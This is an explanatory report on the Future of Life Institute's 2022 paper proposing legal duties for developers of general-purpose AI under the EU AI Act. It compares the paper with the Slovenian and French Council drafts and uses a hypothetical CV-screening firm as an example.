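# The Future of Life Institute's 2022 paper "General Purpose AI and the AI Act"

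## Why the draft AI Act left general-purpose AI out

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Before then, the EU's institutions argued at length over general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for many different tasks. The usual example is a large language model, which can draft a letter, translate a contract or grade an essay. Early in that debate, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a six-page paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), asking the EU to put legal duties on the developers of such systems.

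The draft AI Act put almost no obligations on general-purpose AI. This resulted from how the Commission's proposal sorted products, but a later draft, from November 2021, made it an explicit choice.

### How the Commission's proposal worked

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) had 85 articles and nine annexes, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). It extended to AI a method the EU already used to regulate machinery and medical devices. Under this method, the manufacturer must show before sale that the product meets certain requirements. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on it and may sell it anywhere in the Union.

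The proposal based a company's obligations on the risk class of its system. It banned a few practices outright, including social scoring by public authorities. Most of its requirements applied to high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of an already regulated product or had a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A lighter rule required disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, so that people would know they were dealing with a machine or looking at a fabricated image. Only voluntary codes of conduct applied to all other systems.

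A system's place in this scheme depended on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider intended for it, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software that matches faces to sort holiday photographs may be nearly the same program as software that picks suspects out of a crowd, but the second would face far stricter rules. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, stress how heavily the proposal relied on this concept. Their subtitle compares the treatment of general-purpose AI to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

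Two roles matter for what follows. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. The *user* is the company or authority that operates the system in its work (the adopted Act calls it the "deployer"). Users of a high-risk system had to follow the instructions, watch how it performed and keep some records. Nearly everything else fell on the provider, including the seven core requirements in Articles 9 to 15:

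- a risk management system (Article 9)
- governance of the training, validation and testing data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- automatic record-keeping (Article 12)
- clear information for users (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

Before selling a system, the provider had to put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check against these requirements. Providers of Annex III systems generally carried out this check themselves. The proposal called for a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to do such checks, only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. AI inside an already regulated product went through that product's existing procedure. The Commission reasoned that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety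 than with the new field of AI, so outside checks should be limited at first.

The draft was still only a Commission proposal. To become law, it had to be approved in the same form by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, and each could amend it. Member states hold the Council presidency in turn for six months each. The presiding state circulates *compromise texts*, drafts meant to reconcile the governments' positions, until the governments settle on a common one. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiate the final wording in closed meetings called *trilogues*. According to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), the AI Act negotiators worked from the Commission's original proposal, a Council position of December 2022 and Parliament's amendments of June 2023.

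### A system with no purpose of its own

A company might rent out a language model and accurately describe it as a tool for working with text. Because this intended purpose is not recruitment, credit scoring or anything else in Annex III, the model is not high-risk and Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to it. Customers may well use it to rank job applicants, and the company may well expect them to, but the classification depends on the stated use.

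Article 9 of the proposal required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as part of risk management, but only for systems that were already high-risk. The requirement therefore applied too late to close the gap.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, raised the problem early, in an October 2021 letter to Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament working on the Act. The letter, *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?*, used the example of GPT-3, a text-generating model that the American company OpenAI had introduced in 2020. ICCL feared that the provider of a system with indeterminate uses could pick the lowest risk category by default. It wanted an external body to assess such systems for all foreseeable uses and misuses before deployment, and it wanted those uses listed in the public EU database of high-risk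 systems.

ICCL also objected to the draft's definition of an AI system as software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It argued that a system with indeterminate uses has no given set, so GPT-3 would not even count as AI under the AI Act. This seems the weaker of its two points, since one can equally say that the person typing the request supplies the objective. The concern about risk categories does not depend on this argument.

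### Article 52a

The Council's first response came from Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021. Eighteen member states had sent written comments. The presidency's compromise text of 29 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), revised Articles 1 to 7, but the presidency ran out of time for Articles 8 to 22. The text nonetheless added a new single-article title on general-purpose AI systems. The cover note does not attribute the idea to any member state.

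Under the first of Article 52a's four paragraphs, selling, supplying or using a general-purpose AI system did not "by themselves only" bring that system under the Act. Under the second, anyone who marketed such a system under their own name, or used one, for a purpose the Act regulated counted as its provider and took on the provider's duties. The third applied the same rule to anyone who built a general-purpose system, modified or not, into their own regulated product. The fourth applied these rules to open-source software as well.

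The definition was elsewhere, in recital 70a. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They guide interpretation but impose no duties.) It covered systems "able to perform generally applicable functions", and gave as examples translating text, answering questions, detecting patterns, recognising speech or images, and generating video or audio. This was broad enough to include a program that only transcribes speech, though few people would group such a program with GPT-3. The recital explicitly said that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose.

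Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reported that general-purpose AI systems stayed outside the law unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. This is closer to the text than the account in Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, which reported that the Council version excluded all such systems. A high-risk use still triggered the duties, but they fell on someone other than the original developer.

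Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text*, found that the Slovenian draft left much of the Commission's original largely unchanged but made some significant changes. For the developer of a language model, Article 52a mostly confirmed what the definition of intended purpose already implied, but it added certainty. Under the Commission's wording, a regulator could at least have argued that a model's marketing hinted at some high-risk use, whereas Article 52a exempted such models by default. ICCL concluded in a February 2022 update to its web page that the Council's text had not fixed the errors of scope.

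There was still a reasonable case for the article, because the high-risk requirements only make sense relative to a use. Training data, for instance, had to suit the setting where the system would operate and the people it would be used on. A developer cannot show that if it does not know whether its model will rank job applicants or summarise football matches. The company that chooses the use can show it, but may know very little about the model.

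### The firm that screens CVs

Suppose a European firm with ten employees sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The firm cannot afford to train its own language model, so it rents one from a large American developer. It sends each CV to the developer's servers with instructions on what to look for, then shows the employer the resulting ranking.

Screening applications is a form of recruitment, so the tool is high-risk. Article 52a makes the firm its provider, and the employers who buy it are users. The American developer has supplied a general-purpose AI system, which does not by itself create any obligations. The firm must therefore meet all seven core requirements, though it has only part of what it needs to do so.

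| Requirement | What the firm can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Work out how a bad ranking harms applicants | The model's known failures and the results of past tests |
| Data governance (Art. 10) | Check any CVs it collects for testing | The contents of the training data, and their gaps and errors |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Describe its own software and instructions | An account of how the developer trained and validated the model |
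| Record-keeping (Art. 12) | Log every ranking | Little or nothing |
| Information for users (Art. 13) | Write a manual for employers | The model's limitations, where the developer has not published them |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Let a recruiter review and overrule the ranking | Little or nothing |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Measure accuracy on its own test cases | Evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data |

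Data governance is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Under the draft, the data behind a high-risk system had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. The firm has never seen the text the American developer used to train the model. If that text links certain names or religions with crime, the ranking may reflect it, and the firm can find out only by testing the model from the outside. Such tests can reveal that applicants with Muslim names score lower, but they cannot show that the training data were representative.

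The firm must also sign a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance with every requirement, and keep the documentation available for ten years. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, may demand full access to the training, validation and testing data and, on a reasoned request, access to the source code. The firm has neither the data nor the code for the underlying model. Any change that may affect compliance requires a new conformity assessment, but the developer could update the model without the firm knowing what had changed.

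Because CV screening is self-assessed, no outside body would catch any of this before the tool went on sale, and the firm would be certifying facts it had no way to check.

Under recital 70a of the Slovenian draft, providers of general-purpose AI systems "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies further down the chain, but Article 52a contained no matching obligation. The recital also added little, since the Commission's proposal already had a similar line about suppliers of pre-trained models. A ten-person company that needed the developer's help therefore had to negotiate for it by contract, and had little to bargain with. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) made the same point about European companies in general: they build on mostly American systems whose full risks they are in no position to understand.

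Oddly, the second paragraph of Article 52a also covered anyone who used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose. An employer who skipped the firm's tool and pasted applications straight into the rented model would also have become a provider, and would have had to meet the same seven requirements without a software team.

### The Future of Life Institute comes to Brussels

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was new to this debate. The physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it in 2014, according to a Politico profile retold by NEWS.am. It opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, just as work on the Commission's proposal was beginning. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, led the European work, and Risto Uuk joined as a policy researcher. In an online question-and-answer session in January 2022, they gave FLI's European priorities as regulating lethal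 autonomous weapons and reducing the risk from increasingly powerful AI, including existential risk (a threat to the survival of humanity or civilisation).

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) got its money largely from technology entrepreneurs. On its *Finances* page, it credits Elon Musk with funding its first grant programme for AI safety research and reports a major unconditional gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In its entry *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, InfluenceWatch values that gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. NEWS.am also lists Jaan Tallinn, known for his part in Skype, among the backers. FLI says it takes no donations from Big Tech, which matters for a group asking the EU to regulate the largest AI developers.

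The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was interested in general-purpose systems before the Slovenian draft introduced Article 52a. It published its first position on the Act, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, on 4 August 2021, almost four months earlier. According to the course notes *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, the paper warned of GPT-3's tendency to complete sentences about Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder. It also forecast that "Future AI systems will be even more generalised than GPT-3", as quoted in a second set of notes, *Brakel2021FLIPosition*. From this FLI concluded that the law should require a risk assessment covering all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses, instead of sorting systems by a few stated purposes.

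According to the *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021), published that September, the proposal would regulate an AI that assesses students' performance but not the same AI when it gives biased recommendations in teaching materials.

The remedy is difficult to apply, as *Brakel2021FLIPosition* illustrates with the image generator DALL-E, because the misuses of such a system may be endless and no developer can assess them all. A workable rule would have to settle how far ahead a developer must look and what it owes to companies whose uses it did not foresee. The Slovenian presidency avoided that problem by exempting the developer and leaving the assessment to whichever downstream company chose a use for the system.

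## What the paper argued and proposed

The Future of Life Institute wanted the developer to do much of that assessment. It published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* in May 2022, with Risto Uuk as the contact. Open Future's short notice of the publication, *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022), is dated 1 May. Two of the paper's six pages describe general-purpose AI and argue for regulating it. Two more set out a definition and three new articles, each with a short explanation.

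Two versions of the paper are online. The one on the Future of Life Institute's website names 24 examples of general-purpose systems, one of them listed only as "Robotics". The other, on a website about the AI Act, names nine and has more polished explanations. The proposed articles are identical in both.

The articles proposed in the May paper had already appeared word for word in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) March recommendations, as one of ten topics. The May paper added two pages of background but left out a related March proposal that the planned AI Board, which was to advise the Commission, should monitor whether the rules for general-purpose AI were working. Anyone tracing the articles' influence therefore has to start in March or earlier. FLI credited Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, with suggesting a version of its approach in a draft opinion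 for the legal affairs committee.

### The case for duties on developers

FLI took its main argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. In the paper series ALLAI's *AIA in-depth*, the organisation objected to excluding systems from the Act because exclusions would weaken its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute drew on a different ALLAI point, about innovation. If the Act leaves general-purpose AI out, the companies that apply it must do all the work of compliance, which a small firm may find too expensive or technically impossible. European firms might then lose access to the best systems and fall behind American and Chinese competitors. Help from the developer would not solve this, because the firm would still depend on the developer and have no proper way to seek redress for damage. (None of FLI's proposed articles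 creates a right to redress, however.)

This describes the CV-screening firm's position well. Boine and Rolnick later reached a similar view of the companies and public bodies that use such systems. They expected these users to ignore the rules, avoid general-purpose AI in high-risk settings, or take on the cost of inspecting the training data and adapting the model. They thought the last was unlikely because many users are local authorities, schools and courts with few resources.

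FLI also argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system could affect hundreds of applications. A language model's bias against Muslims might appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and people might notice it only once small companies started experimenting. Muller (2023) extended the point in *General Purpose AI*, a policy brief for ALLAI, arguing that if fewer models inform more decisions, their biases can become a structural feature of society. If one employer's software ranks an applicant too low, the next employer could be using the same model.

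According to FLI, developers are best placed to foresee how people will use and misuse their systems, but it also reported that GPT-3 had surprised its own developers by learning to write simple programs. The two claims are compatible if "best placed" only means better placed than the customers. Developers probably are better placed to foresee how a model behaves, but a firm that sells recruitment software will know more than the developer about how recruiters use it.

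Finally, FLI argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default, because companies can apply software to a new field much faster than the EU can pass a law.

The paper argues from product safety, fundamental rights and the interests of small business. These arguments suited the AI Act, which rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The paper never mentions human extinction, though FLI's staff had named existential risk as a priority only four months earlier.

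### The incidents FLI cited

FLI wrote that general-purpose systems had already spread extremist content, shown anti-Muslim bias and revealed personal data. It also gave the misleading example of a chatbot built using GPT-3 that "told a person to commit suicide".

FLI's source was *Doctor GPT-3*, a blog post by the health technology company Nabla, in which Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire tested GPT-3 on six kinds of medical task, from booking appointments to diagnosis. In the mental health support test, the model answered yes when asked whether the questioner should commit suicide. No real patient took part. The post describes the model as answering "us", and a news report in the AI Incident Database calls the questioner a "mock patient". Nabla's team concluded that GPT-3 was far from ready for such work.

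The test does support the narrower point that a company further down the chain still had to find out for itself how the model would fail, even though OpenAI's guidelines already described healthcare as high-stakes and medical or psychiatric diagnosis as an unsupported use. Later in the debate, Muller described the reported suicide of a Belgian man after a long conversation with a chatbot running on a language model. The man's wife said the conversation had led to his death.

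### What counts as general-purpose

FLI's Article 3 defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, question answering and translation, and that "is able to have multiple intended and unintended purposes". The list of functions came almost unchanged from the Slovenian presidency's recital. The part about purposes differed from the Slovenian draft, which treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose.

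The Future of Life Institute illustrated the definition with an image recognition system that can identify both skin cancer and potholes. This system has two intended purposes, and general-purpose systems "can have many more". FLI gave no minimum, but the example implies that two tasks are enough, which is a very low bar. The maker of such a system knows both uses and could check it against the rules for each, so the Act's ordinary rules would work well enough.

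Both copies of the paper list AlphaStar, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as an influential general-purpose system, although it plays only one video game, StarCraft II. FLI may have been thinking of its training methods, which researchers could apply elsewhere, but the paper's definition covers only systems.

The low threshold could also have covered the CV-screening firm. If its tool ranked applications and drafted the rejection letters, it would have two purposes, and the firm itself could have become the provider of a general-purpose system, with all the duties FLI had designed for large American developers.

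Later in 2022, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and four co-authors, including Uuk and Boine, proposed a better definition in *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*. Four of the five worked for FLI at the time. They defined a general-purpose system as one that can perform or adapt to several distinct tasks, including some its developers did not deliberately train it for. This definition, they explained, excludes a bundle of fixed-purpose systems sold as one product. It therefore covers GPT-3 but excludes the skin-cancer and pothole detector if its maker trained it for both tasks.

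AlphaStar would presumably not count as general purpose AI either, though the institute did count MuZero, another DeepMind game-playing system. This is odd because MuZero is trained separately on each game.

The new definition still depended on what counts as a "distinct task". *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) took up this question, collecting rival definitions and comparing four ways of identifying general-purpose systems, based on published research rather than new tests. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin wanted a method that was practical, worked for many kinds of AI and would remain usable as the technology changed.

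A regulator could count the tasks a system can perform. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society had suggested a threshold of perhaps ten tasks from an official EU list, but no such list exists. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements and a coarser list of 300 work activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. O\*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising on" them as separate tasks. A threshold of ten could therefore be very hard or very easy to meet, depending on how finely the list divides tasks.

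Another option was to measure how well a system performs its tasks. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but it would do it badly, and a performance test would show this. Regulators would still have to set a threshold, and developers might deliberately score below it to avoid regulation.

"General Purpose AI and the AI Act" also discussed adaptability, meaning how easily a system takes on new tasks, sometimes from a few examples or none. It cited AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found that the right prompts let them use GPT-3's other abilities through the game, so a product with one stated purpose still had general capabilities.

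Their last candidate was emergence, the appearance of new abilities as developers make a system larger. They considered emergent abilities good evidence that a system is general-purpose, but the absence of such abilities proves little. Most of the known examples came from large language models.

Uuk and colleagues recommended that a system count as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four measures, though they thought regulators should ideally use the measures together. They did not propose the thresholds. They also wanted to exclude narrow systems, but under their rule a single threshold set too low would let them qualify.

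The EU's loose draft definition of general-purpose AI was already causing problems. Uuk and colleagues cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems met the definition, and another 13% were unsure. They warned that it might even cover linear regression, a basic statistical method for fitting a line to data. The EU's definition relied on much the same list of functions as FLI's own Article 3.

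### The six duties in Article 4a

Article 4a set out the duties that the provider of a general-purpose system would have. Some would have mattered much more than others to the CV-screening firm.

| Duty on the developer | What the firm would gain |
|---|---|
| (a) Meet Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | A developer with a legal duty to secure the model |
| (b) Meet the other core requirements "to the fullest extent possible" | Possibly better data and documentation, depending on what counts as possible |
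| (c) Assess reasonably foreseeable misuse | Little, since ranking applicants is not obviously misuse |
| (d) Give safety information and instructions to users and others in the supply chain | An account of the model's risks and limits, without having to bargain for it |
| (e) Regularly check for new risks | Later warnings, if the developer passes them on |
| (f) Register the system in the EU database | A public entry to consult before choosing a model |

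The safety information in (d) would have helped most. This duty turned the Slovenian recital's call for cooperation into an obligation, but it did not specify how much the developer had to disclose, and it gave the firm no right to see the training data.

The misuse duty in (c) is narrower than FLI's explanation of it. FLI justified the duty by pointing to "reasonably foreseeable use", a common idea in product safety law, and wrote of "foreseeable uses and misuses", but the article covers only misuse. Ranking job applicants with a language model is ordinary use rather than misuse, so the developer could arguably ignore recruitment altogether. ALLAI's own proposal avoided this problem by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if a high-risk use was reasonably foreseeable.

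"Misuse" is hard to define when a system has no single intended purpose. The adopted Act has the same problem. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) points out that its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse relies on an intended purpose without making clear whose intention counts.

A deeper problem with (a) and (b) is that Articles 9 to 15 presuppose an intended purpose, and FLI did not propose to change them. Article 15, for example, is the one requirement FLI made absolute. As Boine and Rolnick note, it demands an appropriate level of accuracy "in the light of" a system's intended purpose, and a recruitment system may need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs.

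Boine and Rolnick compare the developer of a language model with a manufacturer of geotextiles, fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. The manufacturer must meet one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams, and it can do so because it knows both uses. A language model has far too many uses for this, and choosing different data and training methods for each would defeat the point of a general system. Boine and Rolnick conclude that the developer could not comply even if it wanted to.

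Muller went through Articles 9 to 15 one by one and came close to the opposite conclusion. Only a few elements looked difficult for the developer of a general-purpose system, and some were things only the developer could do. For example, a company further down the chain may be unable to add logging if the developer has not built it into the model. Muller also pointed out that Article 10 already required providers to identify gaps in their training data and explain how to address them. The American developer could tell the CV-screening firm, for instance, that the training data contained few Maltese CVs, and the firm could collect some.

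The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Muller read each requirement in light of the system's "reasonably foreseeable use", a phrase ALLAI wanted to add to the law, and set aside whether anyone could meet them. With that phrase, a regulator could ask whether a language model was accurate enough for foreseeable uses such as CV screening. FLI's articles did not include it, so the developer and the regulator would have had no agreed purpose against which to judge accuracy.

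One clear strength of FLI's Article 4a was that its duties applied to every general-purpose system, whatever its terms of use, so a developer could not escape them with a disclaimer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were trying to reduce their exposure under the adopted Act by ruling out high-risk uses in their usage policies.

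### Outside assessment under Article 4b

Article 4b required a conformity assessment before a general-purpose system went on the market. A notified body would help review the developer's technical documentation and quality management system, meaning the internal procedures that keep a product up to standard. A developer that passed would sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark.

The outside assessment the paper proposed for general purpose AI went well beyond the few outside checks in the Commission's proposal. It would also have been lopsided, because a CV-screening firm could still assess its own high-risk tool, while the language model it was built on would need an outside assessment even if most customers used it to write birthday cards.

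It is unclear what the notified body would have certified. Article 4b allowed the developer to declare conformity once it had demonstrated compliance with the core requirements, apparently all of them, but Article 4a required full compliance only with Article 15. If Article 4b prevailed, a developer that had done everything possible on data governance might still fail, and perhaps no general-purpose system could pass. If Article 4a prevailed, the CE mark on a language model would guarantee less than one on a high-risk system, and the firm could not tell how much less.

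A smaller error is that Article 4b refers to "Chapter 2 of this Title", although the core requirements are in Title III and an article numbered 4b would fall in Title I.

The Future of Life Institute expected the assessment to "guarantee" that systems were accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, which a review of documents and procedures cannot do. FLI also expected it to reduce the burden on the hundreds of companies that build on such systems, but the article gave them no right to rely on the developer's certificate. The burden might have grown for some of them. FLI described the developers as "almost exclusively large multinational companies" based in the US or China, and included no exemption for small ones. If anywhere near 45% of European start-ups really had general-purpose systems, many would have needed an outside assessment of their own.

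### Who counts as the provider under Article 4c

Article 4c allocated responsibility along the supply chain. It relied on Article 28 of the Commission's proposal, which listed when another company takes on the provider's duties, such as when it sells a system under its own name or substantially modifies it. A company that did any of these things with a general-purpose system would become "one of the providers" under Article 4c.

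The next sentence makes the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". Read literally, this means the American developer would stop being the provider once the CV-screening firm met one of those conditions, which is roughly the outcome FLI had set out to prevent. FLI's explanation, however, shows it intended that both the original developer and the company adapting the system could be providers at the same time.

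Even on that reading, the firm would remain a provider and still have to meet all seven core requirements. It would have a better-informed partner, but Article 4c did not settle how the two should divide the work.

That same month, Uuk argued for a simpler arrangement in an op-ed with Kris Shrishak for the news site Euractiv. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022), they wanted the law to treat developers as providers and companies that use the systems for specific applications as "exactly that: users". This would have helped the CV-screening firm far more, because as a user it would have had only light duties and would not have had to certify training data it had never seen. It would also have left the developer answerable for a recruitment tool that someone else had designed.

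## How the Council's 2022 drafts compare with the paper

France took over the Council presidency from Slovenia in January 2022. On 13 May, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its paper, the French presidency circulated a text that put legal duties on the developers of general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) has the same outline as the paper: a definition in Article 3, then new Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. It also drops Slovenia's Article 52a. (The annex still prints that article in full, but the cover note lists it as deleted.)

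FLI's proposed articles and those in the French draft have matching numbers but divide the subject differently. Most of what FLI put in Article 4a is in the French Article 4b, and the French Article 4c is an opt-out that FLI never proposed.

| Subject | FLI's paper | French text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system *able* to perform generally applicable functions and to have multiple purposes | A system that its provider *intends* to perform such functions |
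| Systems with duties | Every general-purpose system | Those that could serve as high-risk systems or as parts of them |
| Core requirements | Article 15 in full, the others "to the fullest extent possible" | Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15 and most of Article 13, but not Articles 12 and 14 |
| "Intended purpose" | Same meaning as before | Possible high-risk use |
| Misuse | Developer assesses reasonably foreseeable misuse | Developer acts on "statistically significant trends" of misuse |
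| Information for other companies | Safety information and instructions for the whole supply chain | Necessary information for companies that build high-risk systems, with protection for trade secrets |
| Risks after sale | Regular checks for new risks | Post-market monitoring under Article 61 |
| EU database | Registration | Registration, through a cross-reference to Article 16 |
| Assessment before sale | With a notified body | By the developer alone |
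| Opt-out | None | For providers that exclude high-risk uses in good faith |
| Small and medium firms | Same duties as large ones | Exempt from the duties on general-purpose systems |

### A narrower and lighter set of duties

Both definitions use Slovenia's list of functions, but FLI's depends on what a system can do, while the French one depends on what its developer intended. AI Dungeon, the fantasy game through which players reached GPT-3's other abilities, could be a general-purpose system under FLI's wording but probably not under the French wording, since its developer intended it as a game. The same is true of a CV-screening tool that also writes rejection letters. The French wording was better for small companies, but it gave every developer some say over its own classification.

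France kept much less of FLI's plan for assessment. The developer would check its own technical documentation against the requirements, and then check that its design process and later monitoring matched the documentation. It would not have to verify a quality management system, which FLI wanted an outside body to review. But the French text made clear that a declaration of conformity would cover only the requirements listed in Article 4b, whereas FLI's articles left open whether a developer had to meet all seven requirements.

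The exemption for small and medium firms, which EU law defines as having fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, would have spared most of the European start-ups that a loose definition might catch. But it could also have covered a laboratory of 100 people whose model hundreds of products depend on, and FLI's argument that one flaw can spread through many applications applies as much to that model as to Google's.

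### Possible use instead of intended purpose

FLI had asked developers to meet requirements that only make sense for a system with an intended purpose. The French presidency dealt with this problem in a single provision, Article 4b(6). Wherever a requirement mentioned the intended purpose, the developer of a general-purpose system was to read that phrase as meaning the system's possible use as a high-risk system or as a component of one.

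A regulator could then ask whether a language model was accurate enough to rank job applicants or assess borrowers, and whether its training data suited those tasks.

ALLAI had suggested something similar with its "reasonably foreseeable use". The French version was wider because a use only had to be possible, but it counted only high-risk uses.

This solves the legal problem but leaves most of the practical one. Annex III covers areas from hiring and education to policing and the courts, and a capable language model could have some role in nearly all of them. Its developer would be like Boine and Rolnick's fabric manufacturer, having to meet the standards for roads and dams at the same time. France softened the demand by letting developers take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account and by giving them no duties under Article 12 on record-keeping or Article 14 on human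 oversight. The CV-screening firm could handle record-keeping and oversight largely on its own, provided the model supported logging.

### The opt-out, and what the CV-screening firm gets

Article 4c exempted developers from Article 4b if they ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions or accompanying information. They had to do so in good faith, and the exemption did not apply if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

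Read literally, this condition would let few developers use the opt-out. If a developer forbids using its model for recruitment, ranking job applicants with it is misuse, and the developer of any popular language model has reason to expect some such misuse. In practice, a national authority would probably have had to challenge the developer's good faith after the model was already on sale, so the condition's effect would have depended largely on how willing authorities were to do that.

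If the American developer permits the model's use in recruitment, the firm is better off than before. The developer then has to manage the model's risks, examine its training data and document how it works, all with high-risk uses in mind. It also has to give the firm the information needed to comply. But it may still protect trade secrets, which could well include the contents of the training data.

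The firm remains the provider of its own high-risk tool and must meet all seven core requirements. Its small size hardly helps, because the new exemption covers only the duties on general-purpose systems. The French text exempted microenterprises from running a quality management system, but the firm has ten employees and a microenterprise must have fewer than ten.

If the developer's terms successfully exclude high-risk uses, neither Article 4b nor its duty to share information applies. The firm is then in roughly the same position as under Article 52a, except that it is also breaking its supplier's terms.

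### The dispute over who should comply

Governments disagreed about the French text as soon as they discussed it. Some member states welcomed the new rules, while others wanted general-purpose AI kept out of the regulation entirely, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that drew on Council minutes of 17 May 2022. The Commission had at first seen no need even to define general-purpose AI, because the Act regulated only high-risk uses, but it now supported a definition.

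Outside the Council, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) were still criticizing the Slovenian draft at the end of May, in the Euractiv article *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*. They opened with a language model that Meta had recently released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes, yet the draft made the model's users responsible for safety. Open Future quoted the article as proposing that developers be treated as providers and their customers only as users.

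Google, by contrast, told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI, according to Schyns. This was wrong, because a company selling a high-risk product kept all its own duties. Google made a better argument in a paper of 11 July, which said that general-purpose systems are not in themselves high-risk and that their developers would find the rules on data, human oversight and transparency difficult or impossible to meet. However, the French text did not require human oversight from these developers. Microsoft later wrote to the Czech presidency, which had succeeded the French in July, that a developer cannot comply with any high-risk requirement without knowing the purpose of its tool. In September the US government made a similar complaint in a paper sent to the Czechs, calling such duties "very burdensome, technically difficult,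 and in some cases impossible".

Microsoft's argument is a good one against leaving everything to the developer, but it doesn't prove as much as Microsoft claims. A developer can describe its training data, and it can test whether its model ranks applicants differently by name without knowing which customers will use it for hiring. However, it cannot test the CV-screening firm's own instructions to the model or how recruiters respond to the resulting list.

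On 27 September ten industry associations asked the EU to drop general-purpose AI from the Act, in a joint statement led by BSA (2022), a software trade association. They argued that the rules would abandon the Act's risk-based approach by burdening low-risk AI, and would slow the uptake of AI in Europe. Their strongest point was about open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify, but they exaggerated it. In a passage quoted in Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022), they claimed that the French proposal would apply "regardless of market placement" and make everyone who helped write the code responsible. The French articles put the duties on providers and covered systems placed on the market or put into service. But a system given away free can still count as placed on the market, so a university that released a large model might have become its provider, and an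 exemption for small enterprises would not clearly have covered it.

Small companies were divided too. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who headed the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech had asked some companies in the alliance's network to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because excluding general-purpose AI would leave them with the compliance work. Allied for Startups did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, but it said it formed its positions with its start-up members. It also pointed out that many European start-ups would come under the rules too. That was a fair worry about FLI's articles, but the French exemption had largely addressed it.

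FLI joined nine other organisations, including ICCL and the network European Digital Rights, in a letter to members of the European Parliament on 25 October. In *Call for better protections of people affected* (2022), they argued that a few rich companies make these systems and that any failure in a system carries over into the products built on it. Customers cannot fix these failures because they do not control the model, cannot process its vast data and do not know why its designers made their choices.

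The letter went further than FLI's paper by asking that developers fulfil *all* the high-risk requirements, with no allowance for what was possible. Unlike the paper, it did not call for an outside assessment. The signatories also rejected the idea that companies using the systems should be "off the hook". Those companies would handle human oversight and any extra testing, logging and documentation that a particular high-risk use required. This division is more sensible than the one in the Euractiv article, but the duties still overlap because the letter also required developers to handle human oversight. One of the letter's examples of harm, "encouraging self-harm", again relied on Nabla's test of GPT-3.

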